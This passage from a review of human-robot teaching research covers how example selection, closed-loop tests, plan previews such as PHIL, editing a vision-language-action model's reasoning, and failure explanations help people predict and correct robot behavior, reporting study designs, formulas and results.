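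The other three groups saw the old and new policies side by side and decided whether to accept the change. One group saw them on the grid they had just corrected, one on a random grid, and one on the grid where the two policies' scores differed most. When the new policy was worse overall, people who saw the grid with the largest difference made the right decision 73% of the time, compared with 42% for those who saw the grid they had corrected. The largest-difference group's final agents also scored higher on average, at 9.8, compared with 9.0 for the random-grid group and 8.1 for the control group.

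People who saw the corrected grid again were more likely to report that it helped them see how their feedback had changed the agent. Their judgments were most accurate on that grid, but they learned little from it about the agent's behavior on the others. Similarly, a teacher who corrects the coffee robot's path around a laptop and then watches it repeat the same path could be reassured without learning much about how it would move in other situations.

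The software chose the grids with the largest differences by using the true scoring rule, which a robot that still needs corrections does not have. Such a robot could instead look for situations where its old and new policies lead to the most different actions, without knowing which policy the teacher would prefer, but Solomon and colleagues did not test this approach.

Written summaries are another option for learned policies. In *From Actions to Words*, Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2026) used a language model to describe an agent's behavior in text, and 75.5% of their participants preferred these descriptions to clips selected by HIGHLIGHTS. This preference does not show that people understood the agent better, and the Pac-Man studies are a reason for caution about people's sense of what they have learned. *InterPReT* (2026) lets people without technical training who are teaching a policy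 read an English description of which features the policy uses, and then watch it act from any starting position they choose.

Most of this research has used simulations. Qian and Unhelkar noted in *Interactively Explaining Robot Policies to Humans* that earlier work had largely overlooked physical robots, and they combined virtual and physical training. In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026), people in a university lobby watched a real arm use a diffusion policy to put cans of soup on a shelf, and rated which kinds of information would help them decide whether to use the robot. The robot repeated the task instead of choosing attempts that would reveal what it had learned, so the study does not show whether chosen examples would work better on a physical robot.

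### From prediction to correction

Most of these experiments measured whether people could predict a robot's behavior or pick the better agent. A teacher must also notice where the robot's objective differs from their own and give input that fixes it. The passengers in the driving study had no objective of their own to compare with the car's. They could succeed by learning that the car cuts in, without deciding whether it should.

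This difference also affects which examples are best. Examples that distinguish the robot's objective from many alternatives help people predict its behavior. To correct the robot, the teacher needs to see a situation in which its objective and the intended one lead to different behavior. The robot has no access to the intended objective, so it can only estimate which alternatives the teacher may intend.

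People in one of Narayan's groups corrected examples of behavior. They saw a path that the robot would not take, explained what was wrong with it and drew the right one. The exercise was meant to teach people what to expect from the robot, and their corrections did not change what the robot did. It had no significant effect on people's predictions, either immediately or a day later.

Solomon and colleagues came closer to measuring the effect on teaching, since people gave more corrections after each comparison. But they did not report whether those later corrections were better. The final agents may have been stronger only because people rejected bad updates, which is still a useful result for a teacher who can undo a change.

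In *Interactive Program Synthesis for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (2025), 20 people taught a system soccer tactics by showing and describing them. The system then gave narrated demonstrations of what it had learned, and people corrected it. The completeness of the learned programs rose by an average of 16.7% (p = .03), although most people had time for only one round, which is good evidence that people could act on what they saw. However, the study compared the programs before and after correction, so it does not show how much the demonstrations helped or whether different ones would have led to better corrections.

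In the coffee experiment by Merker and colleagues, watching a rollout first did not lead people to give more useful demonstrations. But each rollout was a single run, and the robot had not chosen it for how much it would reveal. The researchers had expected that people would struggle to infer the problem from one run. A pair of runs that differed only in where the laptop stood might have made the problem easier to see, but the experiment did not test this.

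## Adapting the examples to what a person has understood

A set of examples chosen in advance works only if the person draws the expected conclusion from each one. Suppose a delivery robot on a grid gets a penalty of 3 for crossing a patch of mud and 1 for each action. In the first example, it takes two extra actions to go around some mud. In a later one, a detour would take four extra actions, so it drives straight through. Someone who followed both examples knows roughly how large the penalty for mud is, but someone who missed the mud in the first could conclude from the second that mud has no penalty. A robot with a fixed set of examples would move on either way.

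*Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) uses the delivery robot as its running example. The method tests people between examples and chooses what to show next based on their mistakes.

### How an example limits the weights

A person learns from an example by comparing the robot's path with another it could have taken. If the robot chose the best path, that path must earn at least as much reward as the alternative:

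θ · (μ_shown − μ_other) ≥ 0

Here θ is the list of reward weights and μ is the total of each feature along a path. The two mud examples give these limits, with the weight on an action set to −1:

| What the robot does | What it could have done | Constraint | Cost of mud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes two extra actions to avoid the mud | Cross the mud | 2θ_action − θ_mud ≥ 0 | At least 2 |
| Crosses the mud | Take four extra actions | θ_mud − 4θ_action ≥ 0 | At most 4 |

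Each constraint limits the possible weights to one side of a flat boundary, a region called a half-space. The behavior equivalence class of an example is the set of reward functions for which the robot's path would still be optimal. It is the region where the half-spaces from all the alternatives overlap.

Doubling every weight would not change the robot's behavior, so Lee and colleagues consider only weights whose squares add up to 1. The delivery robot has three features (mud, actions and visits to a recharging station), so its possible weights form the surface of a sphere. An example is more informative when it leaves a smaller area of that surface possible.

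After both examples, the penalty for crossing mud could still be 2.5, 3 or 3.5. This uncertainty makes little difference to a person predicting the robot's path. Two routes between the same squares of a grid always differ by an even number of actions, and all three values lie between 2 and 4, so any of them gives the right prediction when the only choice is whether to cross a single patch or go around it.

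### Choosing examples that contradict expectations

What a person learns from an example also depends on which alternative they have in mind. A standard IRL algorithm generates alternatives by changing one action and then following the robot's best policy. Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that people are unlikely to think this way. Changing one action can produce a path that avoids the mud at first and crosses it later, which makes no sense for any cost of mud. A person is more likely to imagine a robot with a different but consistent objective, such as one that avoids mud throughout. These imagined paths are counterfactual trajectories, and the method chooses examples that differ from them:

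1. It starts with a model of the weights the person might believe. At first, this includes any weights that make actions costly, on the assumption that people expect efficiency.
2. It samples several sets of weights from the model.
3. For every possible example, it computes the path the person would expect under each set of weights and compares it with the robot's actual path.
4. It shows the example that would rule out the largest share of the remaining weights.
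5. It updates the model as if the person had understood the example, and repeats until no example would add anything.

Suppose that after the first detour, the person thinks the penalty for crossing mud could be 3, 6 or 10. Another two-action detour would fit all three values, so the person would learn nothing new from it. When the detour takes four actions, a person who believes the penalty is 6 or 10 expects the robot to go around. If the robot crosses the mud instead, the person has reason to rule out those two values.

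Lee and colleagues tested the method online with 216 people and kept the data from 212. The participants watched robots in three grid worlds, where abstract shapes replaced mud and other objects so that everyday knowledge would not help. They knew which features mattered but not their weights. They drew the paths they expected the robots to take in new situations. The researchers rated a situation as harder if fewer of the beliefs a person might plausibly hold would lead to the right path. These ratings matched people's performance well, as people got 86% of the easy tests right, 71% of the medium ones and 40% of the hard ones.

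| Tests | Examples chosen with one-action alternatives | Examples chosen with expected alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% correct | 83% correct |
| Hard | 37% correct | 44% correct |

Both differences were significant, but there was no significant difference overall. People also rated the new examples as more mentally demanding, watched each one slightly more often (1.23 times on average, compared with 1.15) and spent longer on each test (2.95 seconds, compared with 2.49).

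The loss on easy tests came from a version that introduced all the features at once, where people got 75% right. Another version gave examples covering mud and actions first, then recharging and actions, then all three. People who saw it got 91% of the easy tests right but reported the most mental effort.

Lee's doctoral thesis, *Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations* (2024), suggests that the examples moved past the early ideas too quickly. The method could not detect this because it assumed that people understood every example. In a later analysis in the thesis, the gain on hard tests was significant in only one of the three grid worlds.

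### Keeping track of what a person believes

Tests can reveal when someone has not understood an example, but the 2022 model could not use a wrong answer. Suppose the model has ruled out every belief in which the penalty for mud is less than 2, and the person then answers a test by sending the robot through mud to save two actions. This answer implies that they think the penalty is at most 2, so almost none of the remaining beliefs can explain it.

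The 2024 method therefore uses a particle filter, which represents the person's possible beliefs as a large set of points called particles. Each particle is one set of reward weights and has a probability. An example or a test answer changes these probabilities without ruling anything out. A particle that satisfies the constraint gets a likelihood of 1. Otherwise, its likelihood falls with its distance d from the boundary:

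likelihood = exp(−κd)

The number κ sets how much the program assumes a person learns from each example. With κ = 0, it assumes they learn nothing. Lee and colleagues set κ to 2 because it worked well in practice.

A simplified example without recharging has three equally probable particles, in which mud costs 0, 1 and 3. After the two-action detour, their likelihoods are 0.17, 0.53 and 1, so the probability that the person thinks mud costs 3 rises from 33% to 59%. If the person then wrongly crosses mud to save two actions, the program applies the opposite constraint, and the probability falls only to 52% because a cost of 3 is close to the boundary at 2.

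When an answer contradicts nearly every particle, the program adds new particles on the side the answer supports. Lee and colleagues borrowed this idea from robot navigation, where a robot has to start estimating its location again if someone moves it without warning.

To choose an example, the program selects 25 widely spaced beliefs from the filter and predicts what a person holding each belief would expect. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization* (2025) also starts from the person's current belief about the reward and selects the examples that should do the most to align that belief with the robot's best behavior.

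### The closed loop

The full method divides the robot's objective into short lessons, each covering a few related constraints, such as the lower and upper limits on the cost of mud. A lesson goes as follows:

1. **Examples:** The robot shows one example for each constraint.
2. **Diagnostic test:** The person draws the path they expect in a new situation, which looks different from the examples and contains more distractions.
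3. **Feedback:** If the answer is wrong, the program shows the correct path alongside the person's.
4. **Remedial example:** The robot shows a visually simple example of the constraint that the person got wrong.
5. **Remedial test:** The person tries another situation that depends on the same constraint. After another wrong answer, they get feedback and further tests, but no more examples, until they answer correctly.

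Someone who passes the diagnostic test goes straight to the next lesson. Education research has found that recalling material helps people learn it, so the tests also serve as practice.

Lee and colleagues recruited 206 people online and analyzed the data from 204, with 68 in each of three conditions. One group saw only examples, chosen in advance by the 2022 method. Another also took diagnostic tests and received feedback. The third went through the full loop. Everyone learned about two robots, the delivery robot and one that could ride a skateboard or follow a path to save energy. The skateboard robot was harder to predict, because whether it should fetch the skateboard depends on how far away the skateboard is and how far the robot still has to go.

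After the lessons, people predicted each robot's path in six new situations. The researchers measured regret, which is how much less reward the predicted path earns than the best path. On their scale, a needless trip through mud adds 0.64 to regret.

| Condition | Average regret | Delivery robot | Skateboard robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.62 |
| Examples, tests and feedback | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.41 |
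| Full loop | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.33 |

The full loop reduced regret by 43% compared with examples alone (p = .027). The middle condition did not differ significantly from either of the others. Most of the benefit came from the skateboard robot. For the delivery robot, the full loop reduced regret by about 0.05 per test, a quarter of the penalty for one wasted action.

The three groups went through about the same number of examples and tests, with a median of 11 for the delivery robot and 22 for the skateboard robot, so longer lessons are unlikely to explain the full loop's advantage. However, the researchers ran the full-loop condition first to find these medians, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Lee also reports in the thesis that a first analysis, which scored each answer as right or wrong, found no significant differences. The researchers then used regret because it is more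 precise, but the p-value does not account for the first analysis. The result is promising, and an independent replication would make it much more convincing.

People did not notice the improvement, and their ratings of how well they understood the robots did not differ significantly among the groups (p = .41). One person in the full loop wrote, "Each time I thought I understood the best strategy I was proved wrong." With the skateboard robot, people in the middle condition found the lessons less usable than those who saw only examples. Lee and colleagues suggest that people get frustrated when they learn they have misunderstood something and then get no further instruction.

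People could also predict a robot's behavior without knowing its objective very well. When Lee asked them to guess the weights, only 40 of the 68 people in the full loop got all the signs right for the delivery robot, and 37 of 68 did for the skateboard robot. The others got at least one sign wrong, such as by treating a penalty as a reward.

Telling people the weights might seem simpler. Lee tried this in a follow-up, displaying the numbers throughout the lesson and the tests:

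| What people received | Average regret | Self-rated understanding, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights only | 0.66 | 4.21 |
| Full loop | 0.24 | 3.65 |
| Both | 0.22 | 4.19 |

People who received only the weights rated their understanding of the robots higher than people in the full loop did, but they predicted the robots' behavior much less accurately. They gave these ratings before taking the tests, and unlike the other groups, they had not practiced drawing paths. The full-loop group's averages are identical in the two studies, so Lee probably used the same group in both, which would mean the follow-up is not an independent replication of the original result.

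### Contrast and variation

Theories of how people learn concepts offer some guidance on arranging examples. In *Revisiting Human-Robot Teaching and Learning Through the Lens of Human Concept Learning*, Booth, Sharma and colleagues used two such theories to review 35 papers on teaching robots and understanding their behavior.

According to Analogical Transfer Theory, people understand new things by matching them to familiar ones. Two things are easier to compare when they line up, as when two robot paths start and end in the same places. In one experiment cited in the review, novices who compared two negotiation cases learned the strategy behind them better than those who studied the cases separately.

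According to Variation Theory, people have to see something vary before they can tell how it matters. It recommends four steps, which might look like this for the delivery robot:

1. **Repetition:** The robot makes the same delivery on the same map several times.
2. **Contrast:** The map stays the same, but the cost of mud changes. With a cost of 1 the robot crosses the mud, and with a cost of 3 it takes a two-action detour.
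3. **Generalization:** The cost stays at 3 while the map changes.
4. **Fusion:** The cost and the map both change.

None of the 35 papers followed this sequence. Methods that choose examples to reveal an objective, such as Huang and colleagues' method, usually show one robot in many situations. This is generalization without contrast, so the person has to imagine how a robot with another objective would behave. In the closed loop, feedback provides some of this contrast by showing the person's path and the robot's on the same map. A coffee robot could provide contrast by carrying the cup across the same table twice, once giving no weight to distance from the laptop and once giving it a high weight. Booth and colleagues did not test the sequence, so the evidence for it comes mainly from classrooms.

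### Learning from mistakes

In *How to help humans understand robots*, Zewe (2022) reports that Booth also thinks people need to see negative examples, which show what a robot is not. In mathematics lessons, students who explain and correct a wrong solution tend to remember the material better later, even when they do no better at first. Narayan tested whether the same is true for people learning about robots.

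All the participants saw the same examples of the delivery and skateboard robots, but they took different kinds of diagnostic test:

- **Prediction:** 14 people drew the path they expected.
- **Self-explanation:** 13 people drew the path and explained their reasoning in writing.
- **Erroneous examples:** 12 people corrected a wrong path and explained both the error and their correction.

Everyone who answered incorrectly saw the right path afterwards. The wrong paths came from common mistakes in the earlier study by Lee and colleagues, such as crossing mud where the robot would go around it. The person viewing a wrong path might not have made that mistake themselves, so some people may have spent time correcting an error they already understood.

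Thirty people returned 24 to 36 hours later for another test. On average, those who had explained their reasoning or corrected wrong paths gave more correct answers than the day before, while those who had only made predictions gave fewer. Narayan interprets this as a sign of better retention, but the differences were not significant for correct answers (p = .59) or regret (p = .23). Only 8 of the 13 people in the self-explanation group came back, compared with 12 of the 14 in the prediction group, so the people who returned may have differed in motivation. Narayan estimates that a conclusive study would need 20 to 40 people per group.

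The written explanations provide clearer evidence. Two coders sorted 363 of them by the kind of reasoning they showed, and agreed on 78% of those they both read. Most of the people who wrote them reasoned mainly about rewards and costs, as the closed loop assumes. Of the rest, four mostly restated the task and three mostly described how confident or confused they were. Asking for reasons may have encouraged people to think about rewards, so the proportions could differ when nobody asks.

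A robot may choose the wrong examples if it makes the wrong assumption about how a person reasons. In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) compared examples chosen for a learner who infers rewards with examples chosen for one who imitates. A learner could reconstruct the robot's policy better when the examples suited its way of learning. The closed loop uses test answers to update the robot's estimate of what a person believes about the weights, but not to check whether the person is thinking about weights at all.

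### The cost in time and effort

Checking someone's understanding takes time. In the closed-loop study, people typically needed 11 examples and tests to learn about the delivery robot and 22 for the skateboard robot, even though each robot had only three weights and the grids had 10 and 24 squares. A teacher would have to go through these examples and tests in addition to teaching the robot, and might have to repeat some of them whenever the learned objective changed. Lee suggests that simple tasks may not justify the effort, which fits the small benefit for the delivery robot.

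A teacher may not need to see all the examples. The coffee robot could put the laptop beside its shortest path, ask the teacher to trace where the arm will go, and give more examples only if the prediction is wrong. But the answer would be harder to interpret than in these studies, where people had no preferences of their own about the robot's behavior. A teacher who traces a wide detour around the laptop might be predicting what the robot will do or showing what it should do. In the first case, the teacher has misunderstood the robot and needs another example, but in the second, the robot should treat the detour as a correction.

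## Previewing robot plans before execution

A preview shows a robot's planned path before the robot moves, so the teacher doesn't have to predict it. The coffee robot could draw its intended route above the table, and the teacher could check how close the route comes to the laptop.

How a teacher uses a preview depends on how far ahead the robot plans. If software has planned the whole movement, the teacher can approve or change it before the arm moves. Many learned policies, however, plan only a second or two of motion before planning again from new sensor data, so there is no complete path to approve. With these policies, the teacher watches a preview of the upcoming motion while the robot works and takes control if the motion looks wrong.

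### Judging a planned path

*Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays* (Rosen, Whitney and colleagues, 2017) tested whether a preview helps people foresee collisions. Thirty-two people judged whether a robot arm would hit blocks on a table, viewing the same 14 motions in three ways. First they watched the real arm with a stop button in hand. Then they saw the planned path on a monitor and through a headset that drew the arm's future positions over the real table. Half used the monitor before the headset.

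| Display | Correct judgments |
|---|---|
| No preview | 60% |
| Monitor | 66% |
| Headset | 76% |

The headset was significantly better than both the monitor and no preview, but the monitor was not significantly better than no preview. People also took 7.4 seconds (62%) less to judge each motion with the headset than with the monitor. Because the no-preview condition always came first, practice may explain part of the gain over it, but not the headset's advantage over the monitor.

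Even with the headset, people misjudged about one motion in four. A collision is also easier to define than a fault like passing too close to a laptop, and nobody in the study corrected the robot. The chair-assembly study by Habibian and colleagues is better evidence that seeing a robot's plan helps people correct it.

### Editing a plan or a skill

A teacher who rejects a path needs a way to change it. *ERUPT* (Ngui, McBeth and colleagues, 2025) describes a headset system in which people ask for a path, watch a virtual arm follow it, and add or move virtual obstacles if they want a different one. When they are satisfied, they send the path to the real robot. The coffee robot's teacher could put a large virtual box around the laptop to force a detour. But a standard motion planner doesn't learn from such a change, so the problem could return as soon as someone moved the laptop.

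An earlier system lets people edit the learned skill itself. In 2021, Luebbers, Brooks and colleagues, in *ARC-LfD*, combined a headset with a method that learns from demonstrations and explicit rules:

1. The teacher guides the arm through the task several times.
2. The software divides the task into keyframes, each describing the range of gripper positions suitable at that point.
3. The headset shows a virtual gripper at each keyframe, tracing out a sample path.
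4. The teacher adds a rule and chooses the keyframes it applies to. A rule can keep the gripper above or below a height, hold it at an angle or keep it over a particular spot.
5. The software discards positions that break the rule, learns the keyframes again and displays the new path. Any position that still breaks a rule appears in red.

The teacher could keep the cup upright by fixing the gripper's angle for the whole movement, without giving another demonstration. The rule would also apply the next time the robot used the skill. However, the headset shows only one sample path, so a teacher who approves it has not seen every path the skill could produce.

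A member of the research team used the system to adapt three skills. The robot fitted an object into a crate that had been turned, carried something over a new obstacle, and poured into a bowl that had moved. Viewing, editing and approving each change took about two minutes. Luebbers and colleagues did not test the system with other users, and Ngui and colleagues measured the speed of their software rather than how well people used it. The two studies show that this kind of editing is possible, but they do not show that ordinary teachers would notice the right problem or choose the right change.

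### Taking over before a mistake

When a robot plans only a little way ahead, the teacher has to judge its motion as it works. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, developed a method for this at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. They call it Proactive Human-in-the-Loop correction, or PHIL:

1. The policy predicts a chunk of 30 actions. At 20 actions per second, this covers 1.5 seconds.
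2. A headset draws the chunk in the real workspace as two colored trails, one for each tip of the gripper. The trails show where the gripper will go, how it will turn and whether it will be open or closed.
3. The robot carries out the first 10 actions. The policy then predicts a new chunk, which replaces the old one.
4. If the trails lead toward a mistake, the operator holds down a trigger and steers the arm with a hand controller.
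5. The policy keeps making predictions every 10 steps, and the headset keeps displaying them, but the robot does not carry them out.
6. When a prediction looks acceptable, the operator releases the trigger and the policy takes over again.

The software treats every prediction made during the takeover as rejected, except the one displayed at the moment of release. It pairs each rejected prediction with the 30 actions the robot carried out from the same state.

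Suppose the operator takes over at step 23 and lets go at step 55. In between, the policy makes predictions at steps 30, 40 and 50. The operator accepts the step 50 prediction by letting go, so only the other two are paired with corrections. The prediction from step 30 goes with the actions from steps 30 to 59, and the prediction from step 40 goes with the actions from steps 40 to 69. Both corrections therefore include some of the policy's own motion after the operator lets go. The prediction from step 20, which prompted the takeover, has no paired correction because the policy made it before the operator had control.

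This rule assumes that an operator who keeps holding the trigger dislikes what the headset shows. The software could label a good prediction as rejected if the operator holds on a little longer just to finish a movement.

After collecting the corrections, the researchers train the policy to favor each corrected chunk A⁺ over the rejected chunk A⁻:

preference loss = −log σ(β [ℓ(A⁻) − ℓ(A⁺)])

Here ℓ(A) is the policy's imitation loss for a chunk, which is high when the policy reproduces the chunk poorly. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how sharply the training distinguishes the two chunks. Lowering the preference loss during training pushes the policy to reproduce the correction better than it reproduces the rejected prediction.

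For example, the policy might start with an imitation loss of 0.3 for the rejected chunk and 0.5 for the correction. With β = 5, the preference loss is −log σ(−1), or about 1.31. If training changes the two imitation losses to 0.6 and 0.2, the preference loss falls to −log σ(2), or about 0.13.

Only the difference between the two chunks matters in this formula, so the policy could lower the preference loss just by getting worse at the rejected chunk. The full training loss therefore also includes the imitation loss on the original demonstrations:

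total loss = imitation loss on the demonstrations + λ × preference loss

The number λ sets how much weight the corrections get. The method needs no reward function, so it works with policies that have no readable objective. But without a reward function, the operator approves or rejects motions without learning why the policy chose them.

### How much the preview contributed

Jiang and colleagues tested PHIL on a real arm with four tasks: picking up a banana, folding a towel, completing a toy cooking sequence with a pot, carrot and lid, and putting a lemon in a drawer. They compared it with HG-DAgger, which trains a policy to imitate the corrections people give when they take over. With HG-DAgger, the operator had no preview and took over when an error occurred or seemed likely. Each method learned from five episodes of corrections per condition, and the robot then made 25 attempts.

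| Policy | Success before corrections | HG-DAgger | PHIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 30.0% | 44.0% | 70.3% |
| Vision-language-action model | 31.6% | 57.8% | 76.9% |

These averages cover all the tasks each policy attempted, with three different numbers of original demonstrations. PHIL's advantage is large, but it differs from HG-DAgger in both the preview and the training method. The researchers separated the two with the diffusion policy, using the smallest number of demonstrations for each task. The average success rates across the four tasks were:

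| Corrections | Trained by imitation | Trained by preference |
|---|---|---|
| Five episodes without a preview | 37% | 31% |
| Five episodes with a preview | 40% | 54% |
| Two episodes with a preview and three without | 52% | 12% |

With imitation, the preview made little difference overall. It helped in two tasks, hurt in one and had no effect in the fourth. When corrections were given without a preview, preference training did worse than imitation. Only the combination of preference training and previewed corrections produced a large gain.

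The mixed episodes make this harder to interpret. With them, ordinary imitation did almost as well as the full PHIL method, while preference training fell below the policy's 16% success rate before any corrections. The results may depend heavily on which five episodes the policy learns from. The 25 attempts measure how reliably a trained policy works, but not how much its success would change with five other episodes.

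The preview had a clearer effect on what the robot learned to do. A correction that begins after an error includes the motion needed to recover from it, and a policy that imitates the correction may repeat that motion when nothing has gone wrong. The researchers counted these unnecessary recoveries in 120 successful attempts by policies trained with each kind of correction. Policies trained on corrections given without a preview made 214, and those trained on previewed corrections made 21. This supports Wang and Fitzgerald's warning that a robot can learn too much from a path that was only a recovery.

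The paper includes no user study and does not report how many operators gave the corrections. It also does not measure the operators' workload or how early they took over. The corrections could all have come from one expert, so the results show that previewed corrections can train a better policy, but not that most teachers could provide them.

### Plans in words

A written plan can cover a much longer task than a 1.5-second preview. In *A Human-in-the-loop Approach to Robot Action Replanning through LLM Common-Sense Reasoning* (2025), people used ordinary language to request changes to a plan the robot had derived from vision. After an average of 2.4 rounds, everyone had a plan that completed the cleaning task. People can therefore repair a plan in words, but the result does not show how much seeing the plan helped them.

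*SHRIMP* (Schroder, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) combines a written plan with a simulation. A person types a request, such as "clear the table", and a language model turns it into a list of steps. The person can open a step to see the smaller movements inside it, change their order or positions, and run the plan in simulation before sending it to the robot. Thirty-five people each tried three versions of the system on a kitchen task. They felt more in control and found the robot more transparent with the full system than with a version that hid the plan and did not let them edit it. These ratings describe people's experience, which can improve without them getting better at finding mistakes.

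A written step such as "move to the box" does not show whether the arm will travel too fast or hit a cup on the way. *RoboCritics* (Kim, White and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds automatic checks of the robot's motion for collisions, excessive speed, dangerous gripper movements, places where the arm could pinch someone, and use of too much space. When a check finds a problem, the person can ask a language model for a revised program and inspect it before running it.

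In a study of 18 people, those who used a language model with the checks produced programs with fewer safety violations than those who used one without them. The researchers also tried putting the same rules in the language model's instructions instead. Over three tasks, those programs averaged 6.3 out of 10, compared with 7.7 for programs made with the checks, though the version with the checks used all five permitted attempts every time. Such checks work for faults engineers can define in advance, so they could detect that the coffee robot will hit the laptop, but not that it will pass closer than this teacher likes.

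### Which steps to mention first

Robots usually describe a plan from the first step to the last. Persiani and Hellström (2025), in *Informative Communication of Robot Plans*, propose starting with the steps that best distinguish the robot's plan from the others a listener might expect:

information(o) = log P(o | π*) − log E[P(o | π)]

Here o is a statement about one or more steps, π* is the robot's actual plan, and E is the average over all the plans the listener considers possible. A statement is most informative when it fits the actual plan but few of the alternatives.

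Suppose a warehouse worker thinks a robot has three equally likely plans. All three include going to the central corridor, two include picking up a red circle, and only the actual plan includes leaving by the bottom door. If the robot is equally likely to mention any step of its plan, and the plans are equally long, the worker's belief in the actual plan changes as follows:

| Step the robot mentions | Probability of the actual plan |
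|---|---|
| Go to the central corridor | 33% |
| Pick up a red circle | 50% |
| Leave by the bottom door | 100% |

The researchers tested this with ten people and 12 on-screen warehouse scenarios. Participants read a growing list of steps from a plan, which averaged about nine steps, and tried to choose the robot's goal from three options. When the most informative steps came first, people identified the goal 85% of the time after reading roughly two steps. To do as well, they needed about half the plan when the list started from the end, and almost all of it when the list started from the beginning. People identified the goal significantly faster with the informative order than with either alternative.

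The participants were trying to identify a goal, but a teacher also has to find mistakes in the steps toward it. If the teacher expects every plan to include carrying the cup across the table, a robot using this method would mention that step late, even though it might carry the cup past the laptop. A robot could mention the most informative steps first and then list the whole plan in order, but Persiani and Hellström did not test this.

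### Editing a robot's written reasoning

Before acting, some vision-language-action models write a short text that describes the scene and what to do next. They then generate their actions from this text, the camera image, and the instruction. A teacher could therefore read the text as a preview and edit it to correct the robot.

In work by Zawalski and colleagues, rewriting a robot's reasoning once per attempt, based on human feedback, raised its success on the hardest tasks from 32% to 80%, according to *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026).

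Trinh and colleagues then measured how far correct reasoning can make up for a wrong instruction. They used ten simulated tasks and changed the object in each instruction, so that "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". In one condition, the model wrote its reasoning from the wrong instruction. In the other, the software replaced that reasoning with what the model would have written from the right instruction. Correcting the reasoning raised the success rate by 47.8 percentage points, but the rate was still 38.0 points lower than when the model had the right instruction throughout. The researchers had predicted a gap of 5 to 15 points.

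In this experiment, software supplied the correct text before every chunk of ten actions, rather than a person. An attempt could last 300 steps, so a teacher doing this by hand might need to make 30 edits in one attempt.

An edit can also correct the text without changing the robot's motion. In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) developed software that detects and corrects faulty reasoning as a model writes it. With a driving model, the software raised the share of correct reasoning from 75.9% to 90.0% and reduced collisions in difficult simulated scenarios by 30.4%. With the robot-arm model that Trinh and colleagues had used, it raised the share of correct statements about whether the gripper was holding something from 69.3% to 90.2%, but the robot completed about as many tasks as before. In one case, the model wrote that it was holding a box of cream cheese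 it had not yet picked up, and correcting the sentence barely changed what the arm did next.

The two studies changed different things. Trinh and colleagues changed which object the text named, and Karnik and colleagues note that this model's actions respond to object names but not to spatial terms. A teacher might therefore redirect the arm by changing "bowl" to "cup", but adding "stay farther from the laptop" might do nothing. Written reasoning may not reflect what drives the action, so the teacher needs to see the motion an edit produces before relying on that edit.

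### What previews miss

A preview of motion can look right and still leave out the cause of a failure. PHIL's trails show where the gripper will go, but not how firmly it will hold the cup or whether the cup will slip. Schroder and colleagues use a physics simulation partly for this reason. It can show, for instance, whether a bowl released at the edge of a bin will fall in. But the simulation may have the wrong weight or friction for an object, and leaves out anything the camera has not detected.

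A short preview also doesn't show later consequences. At 20 cm per second, a 1.5-second preview covers 30 cm of the arm's path. If the coffee robot starts along the wrong side of the table, its path may look fine until the arm is within 30 cm of the laptop, when there may be little room for a smooth detour. The teacher can get even less warning, because the policy makes a new prediction every half second. If a new prediction suddenly turns toward the laptop, the arm may start to follow it before the teacher can react.

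The teacher also has to be looking at the right thing. Rosen and colleagues expected headsets to help because people would not have to look away from the robot at a screen. *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?* (Qu, Fronk and colleagues, 2026) tested what people notice when the display is in front of their eyes. Thirty people worked with a four-legged robot that searched a cluttered room for places where they had tasks to do. Half wore augmented-reality glasses that drew the robot's planned path on the floor, up to 4.5 meters ahead. The other half saw the same information on a phone.

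The researchers paused the task three times to ask participants about the robot and the room. At the first pause, 13 of the 15 people with glasses knew where the robot was, compared with 7 of the 15 with phones. But the people with glasses were no better at predicting what the robot would do next or at noticing hazards such as an obstacle overhead. Both groups could see the planned path, so the study does not test whether a preview is better than none.

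Eye tracking suggests why the glasses did not help more. People wearing them looked less at a map, but they looked at the graphics floating in the room instead. Both groups spent about 29% to 30% of their viewing time on the room itself. A teacher watching the coffee robot's colored trails could likewise miss the cup starting to tilt or someone reaching across the table.

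## Explaining failures so that people can repair them

A robot can fail even when its plan looked right in a preview, because the cup was out of reach or something blocked the camera's view. Often a person nearby could fix the problem easily if they knew what it was. Getting from a failed grasp to a repair takes four steps:

1. The robot detects the failure, for instance by noticing that the gripper has closed on nothing.
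2. It finds the cause.
3. It puts the cause into words.
4. The person chooses a remedy, and the robot tries again.

A robot that says only "I could not pick up the cup" has skipped the second step and left it to the person:

| What the robot says | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|
| "I could not pick up the cup." | None in particular |
| "I could not pick up the cup because it is too far away." | Move the cup closer |
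| "I could not pick up the cup because it is too close to other objects." | Clear some space around it |

### Which explanations help people find the remedy

In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021) compared explanations like these. Their simulated robot, a Fetch with wheels and one arm, had to carry an object from a dining table to a kitchen counter. Combining five objects with six causes of failure gave 30 different failures. People could see some of the causes, such as an object out of reach, but not others, such as an error in the robot's controller.

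The researchers recruited 80 people online and dropped the ten who got everything right before receiving any explanation. The other 70 diagnosed six failures without help and then 12 more with one of five levels of explanation:

| Explanation | What it told people about a hidden object |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing |
| Failed action | The robot could not find the object |
| Failed action and cause | It could not find the object because something was hiding it |
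| Failed action and history | It had scanned the table but could not find the object |
| Failed action, history and cause | It had scanned the table but could not find the object because something was hiding it |

After each failure, people named the cause and a remedy, then saw their score. The researchers measured improvement over the first six failures with the F1 score, which penalizes both missed and wrong answers. People who were told the cause improved more at naming it than people who received no explanation (p = .001) or an explanation without the cause (p = .014). They also improved more at naming remedies than people who received no explanation (p = .007), although the overall effect of including the cause was not quite significant for remedies.

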